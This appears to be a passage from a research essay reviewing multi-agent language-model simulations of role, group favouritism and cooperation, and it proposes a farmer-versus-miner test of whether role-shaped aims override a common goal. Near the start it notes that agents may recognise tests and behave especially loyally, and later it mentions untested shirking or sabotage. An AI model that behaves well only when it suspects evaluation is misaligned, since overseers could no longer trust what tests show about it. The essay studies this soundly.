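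**Stated values.** Researchers can also ask farmers and miners how much food the village should give up for ore, and compare the answers across roles and models. Suppose miners running on one model rate the importance of ore at 7 out of 10 and farmers rate it at 4, while on another model the ratings are 8 and 5. The ratings then differ by three points between roles and by one point between models. The same agents should answer several times, since a three-point gap means little if one miner's answers vary by four.

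A copy's choices are better evidence of its aims than its answers to questions about them. A copy working as a miner may write that nothing matters more than ore because miners talk that way in stories, and still give up the ore when the village needs food. Copies with different aims may all say they serve the common good, because training has taught them that answer. Agreement between models is also hard to interpret, because they may have learned the same stereotypes about miners from similar texts.

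These tests become less reliable if the agent recognizes them. Hanson predicts that emulations in unusual situations would suspect the situation was simulated and behave especially loyally. Language models can often identify an experiment's purpose from its instructions, as the PIMMUR audit found, so a miner that refuses one conspicuous bad bargain may not refuse others. Researchers could make the test harder to notice by spreading the offers over many ordinary days and mixing them with trades that help the village.

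## Do copies with different roles pursue different aims?

No study appears to have tested whether a simulated miner would accept extra ore at its village's expense. The closest experiments measured the opinions that copies of a model state, the partners they choose and how they share points, all of which may change when the copies go through different experiences.

### Views that shift in conversation

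In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Song and Wang (2026) simulated a community of 30 GPT-4o agents arguing about a planned waste incineration plant. Their prompts made ten agents environmental advocates, ten supporters of economic growth and ten neutral residents. A researcher joined as a new resident and argued for the environment or for the economy, using either reasons or emotional appeals. Afterwards the agents rated their own positions and their trust in the newcomer.

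The first version of the paper concluded that stances built into the model override assigned identities. It reported, for example, that 90% of neutral residents moved to the environmental side after hearing reasoned arguments for it. The current version is more cautious. After emotional appeals for the economy, 20 of the 30 agents moved by at least one point. Eight environmental advocates accepted part of the economic argument although they distrusted the newcomer, but they moved only from 7 to 6 and still put the environment first.

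A separate count of agents that changed category gives some support to the idea that GPT-4o has a built-in stance. Reasoned arguments for the environment changed the category of 12 agents out of 30, while reasoned arguments for the economy changed two. Emotional appeals for the two sides changed similar numbers (six and seven). If GPT-4o does lean towards environmental views, different aims are less likely, because agents with three different assignments would all be drifting towards their shared model's built-in stance.

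The claim that agents redraw community boundaries comes from a second simulation, in which ten GPT-4o agents spent 75 steps in a café. Their prompts gave them different occupations, goals and acquaintances. The share of their messages that went to agents outside their initial lists of acquaintances rose from 25% in the first 25 steps to 44% in the last 25. Mason, a staff member, and Jonas, a tourist, exchanged no messages in the first 50 steps and then 25 in the last 25, more than any other pair. The owner fell from first to fourth in number of messages sent and received.

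There is little evidence that this was agents dismantling a hierarchy, as the first version of the paper described it. Mason was still on the staff, Jonas was still a tourist, and most messages had crossed occupational lines from the start. The researchers had also staged a confrontation at step 51, just before the new partnership formed. The data show who talked to whom in a single run, and Mason and Jonas mostly talked about frameworks and metrics for working together.

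In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) simulated a 30-round cocktail party with ten identical copies of Claude 2.1 that had no roles, relationships or goals. In each round, agents sent invitations, accepted or rejected the ones they received, and talked in pairs until one partner left.

The agents increasingly returned to the same partners. Lai and colleagues then used a second model to turn each conversation into a list of numbers, so that conversations about similar things got similar numbers. Pairs that talked more than five times moved away from the average conversation, while other pairs moved closer to it. The researchers call this the emergence of divergent "subjectivities", which they define as an agent's perspectives, opinions and values. But they measured the content of conversations, and two friends who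 always discuss music may have the same values as two who always discuss ethics.

The same study also measured agents' choices in a game. Two agents each received $100 and decided how much to put into a shared pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.3 and divided it equally, so each dollar given returned 65 cents to each agent. An agent earns most by keeping everything, but the pair earns most if both give everything. Agents that had not been to the party gave $72.50 on average. Two agents that had often talked there gave $87.80, and two that had never met gave $97.

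Party guests also cut their contributions less than newcomers did after playing against an agent that gave nothing. Newcomers went from $72.50 to $34, while guests went from $100 to about $80 or $87. So interaction at the party moved agents towards the common interest, including guests that had never met each other. One guest explained its contribution by recalling its partner's "thoughtful commitment to the greater good" in their conversations. Remembering polite talk about ethics may be enough to make an agent generous. The guests all came from one party, and one of them belonged to both pairs, so the result is weak evidence of how other parties would turn out, although Lai and colleagues report consistent results with Claude 3 Opus.

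Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, cites both studies as evidence that individuality emerges among agents, and tries to explain how. A program without a language model gave five initially identical agents random experiences and reinforced whichever of four states suited them: calm, alert, impulsive or pessimistic. Liu then gave each agent's profile to DeepSeek-Chat and had the model speak in character. The five agents discussed whether to leave a habitat that was running out of supplies. In one published discussion, the impulsive agent wanted to go and the pessimists wanted to stay, while control agents with no dominant state all asked for more information. Over six runs, an average of 77% of agents named the same peer as the one they agreed with least, compared with 33% in the control groups.

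These disagreements are role-play by design. The program produced the random differences, and the language model expressed them because its prompt described them. A pessimist's statement that it would stay behind was never tested, since no agent ever had to leave.

### Taking sides under arbitrary labels

In 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel showed that people tend to favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran about 4,400 simulated societies to test whether language models do the same. Each society ran on one of 18 models and usually had eight agents, divided at random into groups with names such as Blue and Gold. At first, the agents in a society differed only in their group labels, and they had no common goal.

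For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of another. The program wrote the results into the logs of the agents involved. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions that differed in a single respect, such as whether the prompt included the log. Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to its own group's candidate minus the number it gives to the other candidate. Chen separates two sources of it:

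- The label effect is favouritism with labels but no history, minus favouritism with neither.
- The history effect is favouritism with labels and history, minus favouritism with labels alone.

Chen also ran two versions of the task. In the free version, agents had to give all ten points away, while in the costly version they could keep some.

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
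|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When agents lost nothing by giving, a label alone often produced strong favouritism. This looks like role-play, because small changes to the prompt removed much of it. GPT-4.1 mini agents gave all ten points to one candidate in more than half of cases. The share fell to 25% when Chen deleted a sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, and to zero when agents could keep points.

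The effect of history is harder to dismiss, because agents gave up points they could have kept. The effect grew with the number of rounds and extended to strangers who carried the group's label but had never played. History also made agents more generous overall. Without a history, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model, but nearly all models kept less than three when they had one.

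To find out what the agents were responding to, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. When both groups in the log treated everyone equally, favouritism fell to about zero. When the agent's own group favoured the other group, all 15 OpenAI models did the same. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 models favoured the outsider. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have seen.

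Blue agents and Gold agents can therefore work against each other while following the same rule. Each agent does what its own group has done, and the two groups have done different things. The conflict over points is real, but it can arise without the copies valuing different things for their own sake.

The invented logs replaced an agent's whole history, so they show that a copy with a different past behaves differently. They do not show whether a copy that had been loyal to its group for ten rounds would give up that loyalty. Later experiments kept the real history and added new events. Agents did not leave their group for a richer one, even when moving was free, which could reflect loyalty or a tendency to stay put. On weaker models, many did move when the richer group invited them, though a strongly attached agent should have refused.

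*Truth or Tribe* (2026) also studies favouritism, but it groups agents with similar assigned personas, so its agents differ from the start.

### Tribes at a crowded resource

Mori and Johnson describe their aggressive, conservative and opportunistic agents as "tribes" and compare them to the boys in *Lord of the Flies*. The agents in their crowded-bar game did not know who the other players were. The researchers found the tribes afterwards with k-means, which sorts data into as many clusters as the user requests, in this case three. Since the 154 agents came from 43 separate runs, most members of a tribe had never played with one another.

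The experiment mainly shows how strongly a sentence in the prompt can affect agents' choices. When three agents competed for one place, they exceeded the capacity in 25% of rounds if all their prompts described them as cautious, and in 89% if all described them as optimistic. Agents with no assigned personality also fell into different types, 43% of them aggressive, though the models and the number of places varied between runs. Every agent had instructions to maximize its own score, so the conflict between them came from the rules.

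In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the tribes are real groups, but a program outside the models creates them. Seven agents ran on six small language models, with 124 to 410 million weights. A model's forecast of demand gave a probability q that there would be room. The program then calculated the agent's chance of trying to get in:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

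The program stored a number p for each agent. If q is 0.8, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and tries with probability 0.8, while an agent with p = 0 does the opposite and tries with probability 0.2. The program adjusted p after wins and losses, and moved agents with similar values of p into the same tribe. Most runs ended with two tribes of three and one agent on its own.

These tribes sometimes helped the system stay within its capacity. With two places for seven agents, it exceeded capacity 11.9 percentage points less often with tribes than without them. If the members of each group act together, the variation in demand depends on the sum of the squares of the group sizes, which is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 for these tribes and 49 for a single herd of seven. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves. The models did not choose their tribes or their values of p,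 so the experiment cannot show that copies acquire conflicting aims.

### Tedious work and political opinions

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall, Imas and Nguyen, 2026) tested an idea similar to Adam Smith's view that a life of simple, repetitive work could change a person's sentiments. The study ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent's prompt described it as "Worker C" in a team of four, with the job of summarizing a technical document. Agents on the same model started alike and had the same task.

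Half the agents received clear feedback and had their work accepted quickly. For the other half, a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's politeness and the threat of replacement. Each agent then rated political statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

Agents that had done the tedious work expressed less faith in the existing system. The largest change was in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Pay and the manager's manner made no large difference. The shifts averaged 2 to 5% of the scale, or at most about a third of a point. The change in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was moderately large compared with the usual variation between sessions, and it was the only one of the three models that also became more supportive of redistribution and labour unions.

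A smaller follow-up tested whether the effect could persist after the work ended. Agents wrote a short note for a future instance that would work in a different setting. They rarely mentioned politics in these notes but nearly always discussed their working conditions. New agents read the notes and did the easy version of the job, yet they still expressed less faith in the system if their note came from an agent with tedious work. This test resembles the earlier proposal to exchange copies' memories. The result shows that a written record can pass on a change of opinion to an agent in a new situation, so the effect is not only a reaction to the last rejected draft.

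The agents' responses may still be role-play. Hall and colleagues suggest that the agents were adopting the persona of people who do such work, and they found clear signs in some of the agents' writing that the models knew they were in a study. A note about arbitrary rejections could prompt the next copy to adopt the same persona. The researchers measured only survey answers and other writing, and left it to later work to test whether such agents would shirk or sabotage a task. All the agents had the same job, so the study compares good and bad working conditions rather than different roles.

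### How much the model decides

If experience easily gave copies new aims, societies running on the same model should often turn out differently. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, examined this with the donor game, in which one agent, the donor, can give something up to benefit another, the recipient. The recipient may never have a chance to repay the donor directly, but a reputation for generosity can lead others to help the donor later. They followed societies of copies over many generations to see whether norms of helping those who help others would develop.

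Societies running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated better than those on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which cooperated better than those on GPT-4o. Societies running on the same model also differed from run to run. Both findings compare whole societies, so they don't show whether agents within a society pursued different aims.

Chen's experiment is a much larger comparison of the same kind, and its published figures allow a rough estimate of how much results vary between models and between runs of the same model. In the costly version of the task, the average history effect ranged from 0.01 to 8.04 points across the 15 OpenAI models, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. The confidence intervals, each based on eight societies running the same model, imply a standard deviation between societies of about 0.4 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and 1.0 for GPT-4.1 mini. For these two models, switching to another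 model would usually change the history effect far more than running the same one again.

The models' responses to the newcomer in Zhang and colleagues' community differed in the same way. Across the four kinds of argument, agents' average shift ranged from 0.13 to 0.20 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.90 to 1.33 on GPT-4o, 1.29 to 1.45 on Qwen 3 8B and 1.95 to 2.00 on Llama 3.1 8B. Only two of these ranges overlap, so the choice of model was a better guide to the size of the shift than what the newcomer said. However, the researchers ran each combination only once for this comparison.

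Neither comparison shows that a model has a fixed social character. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect fell from 3.77 points to −0.10. The nine strongest models kept an effect of more than two points under every wording, so it is mostly the weaker models that are sensitive to wording. Changing the common goal can also transform a society, as it did in Project Sid's martial and artistic villages.

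A model influences a society of its copies first by determining what records they are likely to create, and then by determining how they respond to those records. After living together, GPT-6 Astra's agents divided points equally in 590 of 592 replies. They were still capable of favouritism, and responded strongly when Chen gave them an invented history in which the groups had favoured their own members. Left to themselves, the copies never produced such a history, so they had no favouritism to conform to. Llama 3.1's preference for the letter M, which appeared only after certain games, worked in much the same way.

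Evidence that the model matters therefore doesn't rule out differences between copies in one society. A farmer and a miner have different records, and the same model could place more weight on food when given the farmer's record and more on ore when given the miner's. Averages for whole societies would not reveal this. Chen's figures, for instance, combine the choices of all agents in a society, so they cannot show whether some agents became more loyal than others.

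### No test of role against common goal

None of these studies gave an agent a lasting role and a common goal and then made it choose between them.

| Study | Did the agents start alike? | Was there a common goal? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No, prompts assigned positions or occupations | No | Stated opinions, conversation partners |
| Lai and colleagues | Yes | No | Topics, partners, contributions to a shared pot |
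| Liu | Yes in the program, but not when they spoke | A joint decision | Statements, choice of words |
| Chen | Yes, apart from group labels | No | Division of points |
| Mori and Johnson | No, most had personality prompts | No, each had its own score | Requests for a place |
| Johnson | No, models and dispositions differed | No, each had its own score | Requests for a place |
| Hall and colleagues | Yes, on each model | A team task | Survey answers, notes and other writing |
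| Vallinder and Hughes | Yes, within each society | No | Donations |

Lai and colleagues came closest to such a conflict, because an agent could benefit by making its partner worse off. But the agents had no roles, and after spending time together they moved towards the common interest. Chen's agents had lasting group memberships and made choices that required them to give something up. But nothing in their instructions favoured the good of the whole society, so a Blue agent that gives its points to another Blue agent has not put its group ahead of a common goal.

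Two experiments described earlier combined roles with a common goal. Project Sid's villagers, however, were prompted every few seconds to choose subgoals that served the village. Mao and Perrault trained their cleaners and eaters on a shared reward, but did not test what either group would do if its usual work began to reduce the team's apple harvest. Takata and colleagues' personality types do not show whether a role would override a common goal, since their agents had no common goal and the questionnaire did not require them to give anything up.

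Copies with different roles may still have different aims, because an experiment that never puts roles and aims in conflict would give the same result whether or not the agents' aims had changed. The studies show that a copy's record can change what it says and how it shares points, so a change of aims is plausible enough to test. They also suggest that many apparent changes would disappear if researchers altered the prompt, the history or how much an agent loses by a choice.

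Researchers could extend Chen's design by calling the two groups farmers and miners, giving them different work for many rounds, and telling all eight agents to maximize the society's total points. In the final decisions, a point given to the agent's own group would add one point to the total, while a point given to the other group would add k points. An agent that cares only about the total should give to the other group whenever k is greater than 1. An agent that also places an extra value w on its own group's points would keep favouring that group as long as k is less than 1 + w, so researchers could estimate w by varying k and finding where the agent switches.

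If farmers and miners both kept favouring their own group when k was 2 or 3, and still did so after reading records of their groups treating everyone equally, conformity would no longer explain their behaviour well. If they switched as soon as k exceeded 1, they would have the same aim despite their different work, at least in that game.
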